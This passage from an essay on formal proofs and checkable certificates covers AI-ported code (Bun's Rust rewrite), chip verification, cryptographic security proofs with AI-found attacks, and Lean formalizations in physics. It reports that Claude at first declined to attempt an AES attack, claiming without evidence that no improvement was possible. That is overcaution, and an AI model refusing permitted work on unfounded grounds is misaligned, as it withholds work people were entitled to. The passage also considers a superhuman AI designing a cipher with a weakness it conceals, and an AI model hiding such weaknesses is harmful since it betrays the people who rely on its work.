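In the paper's own method, one language model translates the specification into plain English without seeing the original request, and a second model compares the translation with the request. If the specification only requires increasing order, the first model can't fill in the missing condition from its expectations about sorting, because it hasn't been told that the program is meant to sort. Averaged over faithful and unfaithful specifications, the method's accuracy was 88 to 93 percent, depending on the formal language.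 A single model that saw the request and the specification together reached 80 to 84 percent. The gain shrank with stronger judges and almost disappeared with the strongest one.

People can also catch errors if they see examples instead of formulas. Shashank describes an online shop where shipping is free on orders of $50 or more and adding items must never lower the charge. These rules conflict, because a $49.99 cart costs $54.98 with shipping, while a $50.00 cart costs $50.00. Shashank's system finds this pair of carts before anyone has written the program and prompts the shop to choose which rule takes priority. A shop manager can make that choice without knowing formal logic.

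### A million lines with no proof

Most large programs that AI systems write still come without any such proof. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, is downloaded over 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using copies of Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust. At the peak, about 64 copies worked at once, and Sumner merged the result on 14 May, after 11 days. He created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in how the project is judged, but he gives a detailed account of the checks and what they missed.

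He merged the port once it had passed Bun's entire test suite on every platform. The suite made 1,386,826 checks on one version of Linux. Two other copies of Claude had reviewed every line, told to look for reasons it was wrong. After the merge, a fuzzer, which feeds a program machine-generated inputs, ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to around 15 fixes.

None of this proves that the Rust version behaves like the Zig version, and in 19 known cases it didn't. In one of these, the Zig code updated a list inside an `assert`, a check that a condition holds. The Rust translation used `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes from release builds along with everything inside it. So the update still happened in debug builds but not in the release builds users would get. An attempt to prove the release build equivalent would have failed at that line.

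The port did achieve partial memory safety. Rust's compiler rejects code that breaks its memory rules, except in blocks marked `unsafe`, where the programmer is responsible for following them. Sumner says that about 4 percent of Bun's Rust code is in such blocks. A mistake there can corrupt memory that safe code uses, which weakens the guarantee for the rest of the code. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI system wrote a week after the merge, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. The first step of its repair plan was to fix "the safe functions that are wrong today".

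Proving full equivalence would have been a poor goal anyway. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs that users can reproduce in the old one, and an exact copy would have kept them all. The right specification was closer to "the same as before, but without the bugs", which nobody had written out. By July 2026 there was also evidence from use, since Willison (2026) found the port running inside Anthropic's Claude Code. Together, tests, review and use seem reasonable for a developer tool with an active team. They give much less assurance against an attacker, who will look for inputs that the tests left out.

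### Why chips suit exhaustive checks

A program can keep allocating memory, so there may be no limit to the number of states it can reach. A chip design with a fixed n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so checking all of them is possible in principle. Model checking explores these states automatically.

A three-bit counter can hold any number from 0 to 7. One such counter starts at 0, adds one at each clock tick, and returns to 0 after 5. A model checker can prove that this counter never shows 7 by starting from 0 and collecting every state the counter can reach. It finds 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the next tick leads back to 0, so there are no other states to explore. If the counter could reach 7, the model checker would return the steps that lead there, and an engineer could replay them.

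Listing the states soon becomes impossible. A design with 300 bits of memory has up to 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Engineers call this the state explosion problem. Modern model checkers often avoid it by looking for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every tick preserves. For the counter, "at most 5" is an invariant, and it rules out 7. "Not 7" is also always true, but it doesn't work as an invariant, because the design would go from 6 to 7 if it ever held 6. The invariant is the certificate, and a SAT solver can check it without listing the states, by examining only the start and a single arbitrary tick.

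Equivalence checking is another routine use of the same solvers. Engineers describe a chip in a language that resembles a programming language, and software converts the description into millions of logic gates, rearranging them to save space and power. To check that a rearrangement hasn't changed the chip's behavior, a tool connects both versions to the same inputs, and a solver searches for an input on which their outputs differ. For example, "a and (b or c)" should match "(a and b) or (a and c)" in all eight possible cases. Two 64-bit adders have 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, but a solver can usually prove them equivalent quickly by working through matching parts of the circuits. If the solver proves that there is no difference, its log can serve as a certificate, in formats such as DRAT.

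Formal verification suits AI-designed circuits well. NVIDIA said in 2022 that its Hopper processors contained nearly 13,000 instances of circuits designed by an AI system. These circuits do arithmetic, so their specification is exact. Engineers don't need to understand the layout as long as the circuit computes correctly and its measured size and speed are good.

### The Pentium bug and what followed

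Chip makers had a strong commercial reason to adopt these methods after 1994. That year Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, noticed that his Pentium computer gave slightly wrong results in a calculation about prime numbers. Other people soon found simple examples. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give about 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374. The chip did division using a lookup table that was missing five entries. Intel estimated that a random division would go wrong about once in nine billion times, which helps explain why testing missed the error. The company offered to replace the chips and set aside 475 million dollars for the cost.

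A chip's wiring can't be corrected after sale the way software can. Intel's competitor AMD brought in the logicians J Strother Moore and Matt Kaufmann, who worked with AMD's Tom Lynch to prove the division method of its K5 processor correct before the chip went on sale. Intel built its own formal verification teams. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (2009), by Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel, describes using proofs as the main way to check the part of a processor that does the calculations, and dropping much of the usual simulation.

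Chip makers now routinely prove that the gates match the engineers' description, that arithmetic units give the right results, and that selected rules about control signals always hold. They also apply model checking to the protocols that keep memory consistent across processor cores. Arithmetic circuits still take effort to verify. In 2023, engineers reported that a commercial tool took seven and a half hours to prove a double-precision division circuit correct, even after they had split up the problem. To check a whole processor, chip makers still rely mostly on simulation with random and hand-picked tests.

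Faulty specifications are a problem in hardware too, especially when an AI system writes both the design and the properties to check. Shashank tested this on four hardware designs. A process that used AI-written properties without checking them approved 23 percent of the requirements that the designs violated. Suppose a property requires a memory buffer to send an error signal whenever data arrives while it is full. If a bug prevents the buffer from ever filling up, the property holds even if the error signal doesn't work. A model checker can detect this by testing whether the buffer can become full.

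Shashank's own process made such checks. It also had language models write two separate formal readings of each requirement, then compared them. It approved none of the violated hardware requirements, but it let through 3 of 33 violations in code because both readings contained the same misinterpretation of an ambiguous phrase. The work is a single-author preprint with only four hardware designs, so the exact rates mean little. Still, agreement between two AI readings is weaker evidence when they tend to contain the same mistakes.

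### Timing leaks and faulty silicon

Logic-level proofs treat a chip as a machine that moves from one state to the next. They usually ignore the chip's electrical behavior and how long each operation takes. In 2013, seL4's developers proved that the kernel, in a suitable configuration, prevents one program from learning another's data, but the proof did not cover leaks through timing.

Five years later, researchers announced Spectre, a family of attacks that use such leaks. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions it will need next and starts on them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results. But the discarded work may have loaded data into the cache, a small store of recently used data that is quicker to read than the rest of memory. An attacker can time a series of reads to work out which data the processor loaded, and deduce a secret from that. The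 processors followed their official manuals, which define the results of each instruction but not its effect on the cache, so a proof that they matched the manuals would have succeeded.

Researchers can add the cache and the clock to the model, as several groups have done for small processors. The proof then covers leaks through those two, but not through power consumption or any other effect the model omits. Which effects an attacker can measure is an empirical question.

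A proof that a chip's logic is correct doesn't rule out physical faults. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading the same rows of some memory chips could flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect now called Rowhammer. The logic of the memory was correct, but its cells were packed so closely that they disturbed each other. Manufacturing defects and ageing also cause errors. Google engineers reported in 2021 that they were finding a few processor cores in every several thousand machines that sometimes calculated wrongly without any warning. Data-centre operators therefore have to keep testing individual chips. These faults are also a good reason to run an important proof check on more than one computer, as the people who checked the Riemann proof did.

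## Cryptography

Spectre surprised chip makers because nobody had listed the cache among the things an attacker could use, and cryptographers face the same problem with every scheme they design. Calling a scheme secure is a claim about every feasible attack, including ones nobody has thought of. A claimed break is much easier to check, because a successful attack usually produces a secret key, a forged signature or a collision (two different files with the same hash). In 2017 a team from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash, and anyone with a laptop could confirm that this once-standard hash function had failed.

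One scheme, the one-time pad, does have an unconditional security proof. It combines a message with a random key of the same length that the sender never reuses, and Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the result reveals nothing about the message except its length. Such long keys are impractical for most purposes. The schemes that protect web traffic use short keys, and nobody has proved them secure without further assumptions. For public-key schemes, such a proof would also show that P does not equal NP. A program can quickly check a private key against the public key, so if P equalled NP, an attacker could find the private key in polynomial time.

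A certificate for a cryptographic break confirms that the break succeeded, but not how it was achieved. Protos' *Project Eleven paid a quantum prize for a random number generator* describes a prize of one bitcoin for recovering a 15-bit elliptic-curve key with an IBM quantum computer. A 15-bit key has at most 32,768 possible values. When another researcher replaced the quantum computer with his laptop's random number generator, the program still found the key. Recovering the correct key was therefore no evidence that the quantum computer had helped.

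### What a security proof proves

Cryptographers define security using a game between a challenger, who holds a secret, and an attacker. A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a tiny chance of winning. The usual proof is a reduction, a method for turning any successful attacker into a program that solves a problem people believe to be hard. If the problem really is hard, no such attacker exists.

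Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme has a short reduction. The public key N is the product of two large secret primes. To encrypt a message x, the sender squares it, divides by N and sends the remainder y. In the simplest game, the challenger picks x at random and gives the attacker N and y. The attacker wins by returning any number whose square also leaves remainder y.

Suppose we have an attacker who always wins, and we want to factor 77. We play the challenger and pick x = 10. Its square, 100, leaves remainder 23 when divided by 77, so we send 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the attacker returns 32, then 32² − 10² is a multiple of 77. Like Cole's difference of two squares, it splits into (32 − 10)(32 + 10), or 22 × 42. Neither 22 nor 42 is a multiple of 77, so each shares a factor with it. The largest number that divides both 22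 and 77 is 11, which gives 77 = 7 × 11.

If the attacker returns 10 or 67, we learn nothing and try again with a new x. But the attacker sees only 23 and can't tell which of the four numbers we started from, so each attempt works with probability one half. The chance that twenty attempts all fail is less than one in a million. Anyone who can reliably win this game can therefore factor N.

### Assumptions that failed

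The theorem does not prove that factoring is hard, that attackers can do only what the game allows, or that winning the game is the only thing users need to prevent.

The hardness assumption failed for SIKE, a candidate for quantum-resistant encryption. Its designers had a reduction to a problem about hidden maps between elliptic curves. In July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published a fast way to solve that problem on an ordinary computer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes SIKE as completely broken in an hour on a laptop. The reduction is still a valid theorem, but it is no longer a reason to use SIKE.

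Rabin's scheme shows how much a security proof depends on its model of the attacker. An attacker who can persuade the key's owner to decrypt messages can carry out the proof's reduction, squaring random numbers and asking for roots until they can factor N. The same reduction that proves the scheme secure against attackers without decryptions therefore gives this attacker a way to break it. SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to remote computers, had a less drastic problem. A 2002 security proof for a variant of SSH assumed that each encrypted message arrived whole. In 2009 Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson showed that an attacker who delivered messages in pieces and watched how the receiver reacted could sometimes recover part of the text.

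The definition of security can also be too weak. Rabin's game uses a random x, but a real sender might send only "yes" or "no", and an attacker can encrypt both words and see which result matches the ciphertext. Researchers had proved that the handshake in the Wi-Fi standard WPA2 kept its key secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens tricked devices into reinstalling a key already in use, which let them decrypt traffic without learning the key. Their attack didn't contradict the proof, which covered the key's secrecy but not when a device installs it.

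OCB2 failed because its security proof was wrong. Phillip Rogaway published this method for encrypting and authenticating messages in 2004, and it became an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed how to forge a message after seeing a single encryption. The proof relied on a component that is secure only under a certain condition, which OCB2 violated when it processed the last block of a message. The forgery was a certificate that anyone could check, and it refuted a theorem that experts had accepted for 14 years.

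A proof assistant would have required a proof that OCB2 met the condition. In *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, Bernstein (2025) argues that such checks are often practical for cryptographers. He spent a few weeks each writing machine-checked proofs for four of his own projects, whose other parts had taken about a year in total. For two more papers, he estimated a few months each because the proof libraries lacked the necessary background.

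### The dispute over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes criticized provable security in a series of papers that began with *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004). They objected that the word "proof" encourages people to trust schemes too much. Some published proofs contained mistakes, and some relied on idealized models or unnatural assumptions. They also pointed out that many reductions are too inefficient to guarantee much security at the key sizes people use. For example, if a reduction turns an attack of 2^80 steps into a way to solve the hard problem in 2^120 steps, but the best known method already solves the problem in 2^112 steps, the theorem doesn't rule out the attack.

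Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that the critics had made philosophical mistakes and misunderstood what theoretical cryptography had achieved. Ivan Damgård was more conciliatory in *A "proof-reading" of Some Issues in Cryptography* (2007). He agreed that people often misunderstand what security theorems mean in practice, and asked theorists and practitioners to think about it more carefully.

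Koblitz and Menezes make a good case against treating a reduction as a guarantee, but a reduction is still worth having. Rabin's reduction lets analysts who want to know whether an eavesdropper can recover a random message study factoring, which mathematicians have worked on for centuries, instead of a scheme that few people have examined. SIKE's reduction, by contrast, was to a problem only about a decade old.

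### Verified implementations

Proofs are strongest for cryptographic code, because the claim that a program computes a given cipher correctly doesn't depend on assuming that some mathematical problem is hard to solve, the standards define the right output exactly, and the programs are short. Such proofs also guard against programming errors. According to Anthropic, these errors, rather than flaws in the algorithms, caused the vulnerabilities that its model Claude Mythos Preview found in major cryptographic libraries.

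HACL* is a library that researchers at Inria and Microsoft wrote in F*, a language for verified programming, and translated into C. They proved that the code uses memory safely, that it computes the functions in the standards, and that secrets never affect which instructions run or which memory addresses they use. The last property rules out the most common timing leaks. The 2017 version took about 23,000 lines of F* to produce about 7,000 lines of C, and Firefox adopted part of it that year. Users of HACL* still have to trust the C compiler. Bernstein praises a proof by John Harrison that applies directly to fast machine code for X25519, a function that browsers use to agree on keys. Users of that code have to trust a definition of the machine language instead of a compiler.

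Microsoft announced in 2025 that it was rewriting parts of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library used in Windows, in Rust. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, where the team proves that the code matches the standards. The library was not fully verified at the time of the announcement.

Klaus and colleagues used Aeneas and a similar tool, Hax, on eight pieces of code from systems that produce proofs of computation. A bug in such code can silently invalidate every proof the system produces. Their most complete result is for a step that folds a polynomial into a smaller one. Aeneas couldn't translate the production version of this step, so they rewrote its core as a simpler model. They proved in Lean that none of the model's 13 arithmetic operations overflows and that it computes exactly the function defined in a formal library. They say the model is equivalent to the production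 version, but the Lean proof covers only the model.

The AI prover Aleph proved two theorems about another function, which decides how much to fold in each round. Together they show that the result never exceeds an allowed maximum or the amount of folding left to do. A function that always returned 0 would satisfy both. Four more theorems about the function were still unproved in May 2026. In Klaus and colleagues' experience, AI provers reliably handled case analysis and simple arithmetic, while people had to find the loop invariants, select lemmas for the harder algebra and write the specifications. They don't give the total hours, but say the work took substantially fewer than seL4 or CompCert, though they verified only selected components instead of a whole system.

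The scale of formal verification may be changing quickly. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, the company used Claude to prove security properties in over 100 open-source libraries within a few weeks. How much protection this gives depends on which properties were proved.

### AI attacks and their certificates

HAWK is a candidate for a digital signature standard that would resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review when Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Anthropic says the model found a hidden symmetry in the lattice, or grid of points, that HAWK uses. The attack benefited from an earlier reduction, a proof that anyone who could efficiently find such a symmetry could attack the scheme.

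The attack lowers the expected work of recovering a HAWK-256 key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. According to The Hacker News (2026), HAWK-256 is only a practice target, and the versions meant for use are HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024. Nobody can run the attack on those versions, so the claim that HAWK needs keys twice as long depends on mathematical analysis rather than a recovered key.

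Mythos Preview also attacked weakened versions of ciphers already in use. LEA, a cipher for small devices, encrypts data in 24 rounds. The model's attack on a 13-round version recovers the key in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best earlier attack required far too much computation to be practical. A tester can check the new attack by choosing a random key and seeing whether the attack finds it.

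Claude's attack on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, covers 7 of the 10 rounds and is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. It requires encrypting 2^105 chosen messages, so nobody can run it. Claude devised the attack in a week, and two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. In its first runs, Claude had declined to try, claiming without a certificate that nobody could improve on the existing attacks, a universal claim that its own attack later refuted.

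An internal Claude model also solved a historical puzzle about the origin of a widely used set of elliptic curves. The US standards agency NIST published the curves in 2000, and many secure web connections now depend on them. The National Security Agency had supplied the random-looking numbers, called seeds, that determine the curves. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reports that Anthropic published an explanation of the seeds on 16 October. They were the output of lrand48, an ordinary random number generator in the C language, started from the computer's clock. The seed for the curve P-256 was the 1,842nd candidate from a run that began on 16 August 1997.

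According to news.at's *P-256 und die NSA*, the recovered generator states reproduce all 160 bits of each seed they explain, and Anthropic published the code so others can repeat the calculation. Claude tried 34 combinations of generators. With 2^32 possible start times and 4,096 candidates for each, there are fewer than 2^50 possible outputs, so a random 160-bit number would match one with probability below one in 2^110.

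| Result | What anyone can check | What still needs an argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HAWK | Keys recovered at the practice size | The cost of attacking the larger sizes |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | The recovery of a key the tester chose | Which keys are harder to recover, and how the attack extends to 14 rounds |
| AES, 7 of 10 rounds | Nothing as simple as a key | The whole attack and its running time |
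| Seeds of the NIST curves | A start time and candidate number that reproduce each explained seed | Whether the curves are secure |

### Trusting the designer of a scheme

The NIST seeds mattered because people suspected the NSA of trying seeds until one gave a curve it secretly knew how to break. A seed taken from a clock reading leaves much less room for this than a freely chosen one, but the agency could still have run the program many times and published the run it liked. The origins of one seed and of the base points of four curves also remain unexplained.

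The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had dismissed the suspicion in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* before Claude solved the puzzle. He cites Koblitz and Menezes, who argue that the NSA would have needed to know about a very large class of weak curves, and that outside researchers would be unlikely to have missed such a class for 25 years.

That argument depends on the outsiders being about as capable as the designer. If a superhuman AI system proposed a new cipher, it might know of a weakness that no human would find in 25 years. It could supply a Lean proof of a reduction, which people could check, but they would still have to decide whether the underlying problem is hard. Their safest choice would be a problem that mathematicians had studied long before the cipher was proposed. They could also ask rival AI systems to attack the cipher. A successful attack would come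 with a certificate they could check, but failed attacks would not prove the cipher secure, since SIKE also withstood attacks until it was broken in 2022.

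## Scientific theories

A scientific output usually combines a derivation, which shows what follows from a theory, with a claim that the theory is true of the world. A machine can check the derivation, but no proof can establish the claim about the world. Scientists therefore have to make assumptions about nature, whereas cryptographers have to assume that certain problems are hard but can state those problems in mathematics.

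Under Boyle's law, halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure. *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues, 2022) proves in Lean that this follows from the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V volume, n the amount of gas, T temperature and R a constant. The proof assumes that the temperature stays constant and no gas escapes. Air in a bicycle pump warms up as you compress it, so halving the volume more than doubles the pressure. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the pump. Measurements also showed that real gases depart from the ideal gas law at high pressure.

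### Derivations in Lean

Bobbin and colleagues also formalized two theories of adsorption, the sticking of gas molecules to a surface. Irving Langmuir's theory assumes that the surface has a fixed number of sites, each with room for one molecule. Molecules land at a rate aPS, where P is the pressure, S is the concentration of empty sites, and a is a constant. They leave at a rate dA, where A is the concentration of occupied sites and d is another constant. At equilibrium the two rates are equal, so A/S = KP, where K = a/d. The fraction of sites occupied is therefore KP/(1 + KP), which is three-quarters if KP is 3.

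Lean accepts this algebra only if the user adds conditions that the informal version leaves out, such as that S is not zero, because the derivation divides by S. Lean also catches errors that people miss. Bobbin and colleagues' first manuscript had the wrong symbol in one equation, which neither they nor the peer reviewers noticed until someone who had read the paper online found it.

A 1938 theory by Stephen Brunauer, Paul Emmett and Edward Teller, known as BET, also had a gap in its reasoning. The theory allows molecules to pile up in layers, and its formula for the adsorbed volume goes to infinity at a certain pressure. The three chemists identified this pressure with the saturation pressure, at which the gas condenses and the volume should also go to infinity. That inference works only if the formula goes to infinity at just one pressure, but it does so at two if a constant in the theory,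 C, is less than 1. When C is 1/2, the second pressure is twice the first. Bobbin and colleagues therefore made the identification an explicit premise for the time being.

Formalizing a theory can also introduce errors. Where a function has no derivative, Lean's library sets the derivative to zero. If velocity is defined as the derivative of position, a particle that jumps instantly from one place to another has zero velocity at all times. Bobbin and colleagues encountered this convention when they formalized the equations of motion, and had to require that position change smoothly.

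Physlib is the largest Lean library for physics. It grew out of a project that Joseph Tooby-Smith introduced in *HepLean* (2024) and later renamed PhysLean. Its contributors take whatever starting point physicists chose in a paper, label it as input, and derive the paper's results from it, rather than trying to derive all of physics from one set of axioms.

Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, set out to formalize a widely cited 2006 paper on the two Higgs doublet model, a popular extension of the Standard Model of particle physics. He chose the paper because he expected it to be easy to formalize and unlikely to contain a mistake, but its main theorem turned out to be false.

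The theorem concerns whether the model's potential energy is stable, meaning that it never falls below some fixed number. Along any direction k, the potential has the form J₂r + J₄r², where r measures the size of the fields and J₂ and J₄ depend on k. The 2006 paper treated the potential as stable if, in every direction, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. This condition guarantees a lowest value in each direction, but there are infinitely many directions, and their lowest values may have no common lower bound.

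In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ is k₂ and J₄ is (1 − k₁)², where k₁ and k₂ are two of the components of k. The condition holds in every direction, yet the lowest values keep falling as k₁ approaches 1:

| k₁ | k₂ | Potential in this direction | Lowest value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.8r + 0.16r² | −1 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6r + 0.04r² | −2.25 |
| 0.96 | −0.28 | −0.28r + 0.0016r² | −12.25 |
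| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lean has checked the counterexample. Tooby-Smith expects little effect on later research, because the error matters only for potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable. As far as he knows, this is the first non-trivial error anyone has found by formalizing a physics paper. He worries that there are many more, since this was one of the first papers anyone tried. A single case is little evidence of how common such errors are, but this one had gone unnoticed for twenty years. Even with a correct theorem, physicists would need evidence of the extra particles the model predicts to show that a second Higgs doublet exists.

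When AI systems do the formalizing, the Lean statement may no longer describe the physics. In an example from *FormalScience* (2026), q and p, the quantum operators for position and momentum, are replaced by ordinary complex numbers. The product ½(q − ip)(q + ip) then expands to ½(q² + p²), but the order of multiplication matters for operators, and in suitable units their product is ½(q² + p² − 1). The missing −½ corresponds to the energy that a quantum oscillator keeps even in its lowest state. Lean's kernel can't detect this substitution, so a physicist has to check the statement for it.

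### Many theories fit the same data

An AI system's theory may be false even if its derivation is right and the theory agrees with every measurement so far, because any finite set of data fits many theories. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

For example, suppose a scientist measures y at x = 0, 1 and 2 and gets 0, 1 and 4. The theory y = x² fits, but so does y = x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2), because the extra term is zero at all three points. At x = 3 the first theory gives 9 and the second gives 15, so one more measurement will rule out at least one of them. But whatever points the scientist measures, someone can construct a new rival in the same way.

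The rivals are still less credible because the extra term looks contrived, and most scientists would ignore it without some independent reason to expect it. They would probably be right, but no theorem shows that simple formulas are more often true. Once a scientist has narrowed the candidates to polynomials of degree two or less, Lean can verify that y = x² is the only one that fits the three points. That restriction then belongs to the trusted base.

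Some theories even agree on every possible observation. For example, Newton's mechanics gives the same predictions whether the solar system is at rest in absolute space or drifting through it at a constant speed. Although this is a deeper puzzle for philosophers, it is less of a problem for users because they can rely on either version.

### A failed prediction has several suspects

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that a theory yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, so a false prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of those assumptions is false. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in 1951 that these assumptions include, in principle, everything else we believe.

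By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated from Newton's law of gravity. Their calculation also assumed that they knew about every large body nearby. Urbain Le Verrier rejected that assumption and worked out where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan doesn't exist. This time Newton's law was wrong, and Einstein explained the orbit in 1915 with general relativity.

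In both cases, Lean could have proved that at least one assumption was false, but not which one. A formal derivation would still have helped astronomers by listing every assumption behind the calculation.

Quine went further and held that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. He is right as a point of logic, but the changes can become very implausible, and people can often test the assumptions separately. For example, astronomers could see Neptune through a telescope, and they searched for Vulcan for decades without finding it.

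### Systems that are never closed

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz similarly argued that nobody can verify a computer model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true, because natural systems are never closed. Arithmetic proofs are about a closed system, in which the axioms fix everything that matters, but the accuracy of a groundwater model depends on the unexamined rock between boreholes and on processes that the modellers left out. A model may also reproduce past measurements because two errors cancel out. They concluded that observations can confirm a model only partially and that models are useful mainly as aids to thinking.

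The 1994 argument applies to more than computer models. No laboratory experiment is completely closed either, so by the same standard nobody has verified that copper conducts electricity. It seems better to treat openness as a matter of degree, since far fewer outside influences reach a sealed flask than an aquifer. Many engineers also use "verification" more narrowly, to mean showing that a program solves its equations correctly. A proof can sometimes show this, and the argument does not rule that out.

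Scientists can reply that they have never needed proof, because evidence can make a theory more probable without making it certain. An astronomer in 1846 might have given even odds that Uranus's path was explained by an unseen planet or by an error in Newton's law. A planet responsible for the path would almost certainly lie within a degree of the position Le Verrier predicted, while an unrelated planet would have at most a 2 in 360 chance of being there if the law were wrong. Galle's discovery of a planet there would therefore raise the odds for the planet explanation to about 180 to 1, a probability of over 99 percent. An astronomer who started with odds of 100 to 1 against that explanation would end up at about 64 percent.

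A program can check this arithmetic, but the astronomer supplies the starting odds and the list of explanations. Any explanation missing from the list gets no probability, however good it is. An AI system could help by suggesting explanations people had missed, though nobody could certify that the new list was complete.

Strong evidence can justify trusting a scientific theory without a proof, as it does for general relativity. But confirmation comes in degrees and is not a substitute for a formal certificate, because someone has to weigh the evidence. That is harder when a more capable AI system has chosen which evidence to present.

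### The equations of fluids and the behaviour of water

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a small parcel of fluid. For a fluid of constant density, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure divided by its density, ν its viscosity and f any outside force per unit of mass. The left side of the first equation is the parcel's acceleration, and the right side adds up the effects of pressure, friction and the outside force. The second equation keeps the density constant.

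Whether a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite velocity is a mathematical question, so OpenAI could present its answer with a Lean proof in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes OpenAI's solution as a vortex that shrinks towards a point as it speeds up, while its total energy stays finite.

Real water can't reach infinite speed. The equations assume that the flow is much slower than sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second in water. They also treat the fluid as continuous, although water molecules are about 0.3 nanometres apart. The vortex would violate both assumptions before its speed became infinite. *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* quotes Florian Schaefer of New York University as saying that this is a case where "the equations do not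 do what the physics would do". He doesn't expect the result to change how engineers use the equations, because they already treat them as an approximation that is good enough within certain limits.

Physicists disagree about where those limits are. In turbulent flow, large eddies break up into smaller ones until viscosity damps them out at a size called the Kolmogorov length, typically around a millimetre (*Thermal noise competes with turbulent fluctuations below millimeter scales*, 2021). *Effect of thermal fluctuations on spectra and predictability* (2023) describes a widespread belief that the equations are accurate for turbulence at all scales because the motion of individual molecules averages out.

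Eyink, Bandak and colleagues (2021), in *Dissipation-Range Fluid Turbulence and Thermal Noise*, argue that the deterministic Navier–Stokes equations don't adequately describe turbulence below about the Kolmogorov length. They calculate that the random motion of molecules becomes important at about that length, which is several orders of magnitude larger than the distance a molecule travels between collisions. For smaller scales, they recommend a version of the equations with a random force added.

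Mathematicians have rigorously derived the ordinary equations of fluid flow from simplified models of molecules. A proof assistant could check those derivations, but they hold only in a limit that real fluids approach without reaching. Whether a given flow is close enough to that limit is an empirical question. Eyink and colleagues support their answer with theoretical estimates and simulations of a much simplified model of turbulence. When they wrote, no experimental method could accurately measure velocities below the Kolmogorov length. They called this gap a crisis for the field.

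The dispute may matter little to someone designing a wing. *Onsager's "Ideal Turbulence" Theory* (2024) also criticizes the ordinary equations for leaving out molecular noise, but finds them reasonably accurate down to about the Kolmogorov length. Engineers' more immediate problem is that the equations are very hard to solve. Justin Beroz, who runs a company specializing in turbulence, told Kovac that roughly half the time and cost of developing a new aeroplane goes into physical prototypes and wind-tunnel tests, and he blames poor software. A proof could in principle put a bound on the error in a program's solution, but not on the error in the equations.

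### An enzyme system of unknown function

Biology often involves much less derivation. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced on 23 September that Claude had found an enzyme system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked 20 for closer study.

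One agent noticed an array of short, repeated DNA sequences in viruses that infect bacteria. The array lies next to genes for a reverse transcriptase enzyme and an unknown protein. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART. The Indian Express's *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, so the claimed discovery is the array and the unknown protein.

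The announcement contains several claims, and they rest on different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Can a machine check it formally? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A recorded DNA sequence contains regularly spaced repeats | The sequence itself | Yes, once someone defines "repeat" and "regularly spaced" |
| The array produces distinct short RNA molecules | Anthropic's laboratory work | No |
| The system may be programmable, as CRISPR is | Anthropic's initial experiments | No |
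| Nobody had described the system before | Anthropic knows of no published description | Only for a fixed collection of documents |
| Claude found it without drawing on other scientists' unpublished work | Anthropic's account of Claude's training | No |

The first is a witness claim. In the invented sequence GTTCACTGAGGTTCTTAGCAGTTCCAGATT, the repeat GTTC starts at positions 1, 11 and 21. These positions are a certificate that a program can check by reading the letters. Real repeats are longer and may differ slightly from one another, so the specification has to state how much variation it allows. The check also can't confirm that the recorded sequence matches the DNA of a real virus, since sequencing machines make errors.

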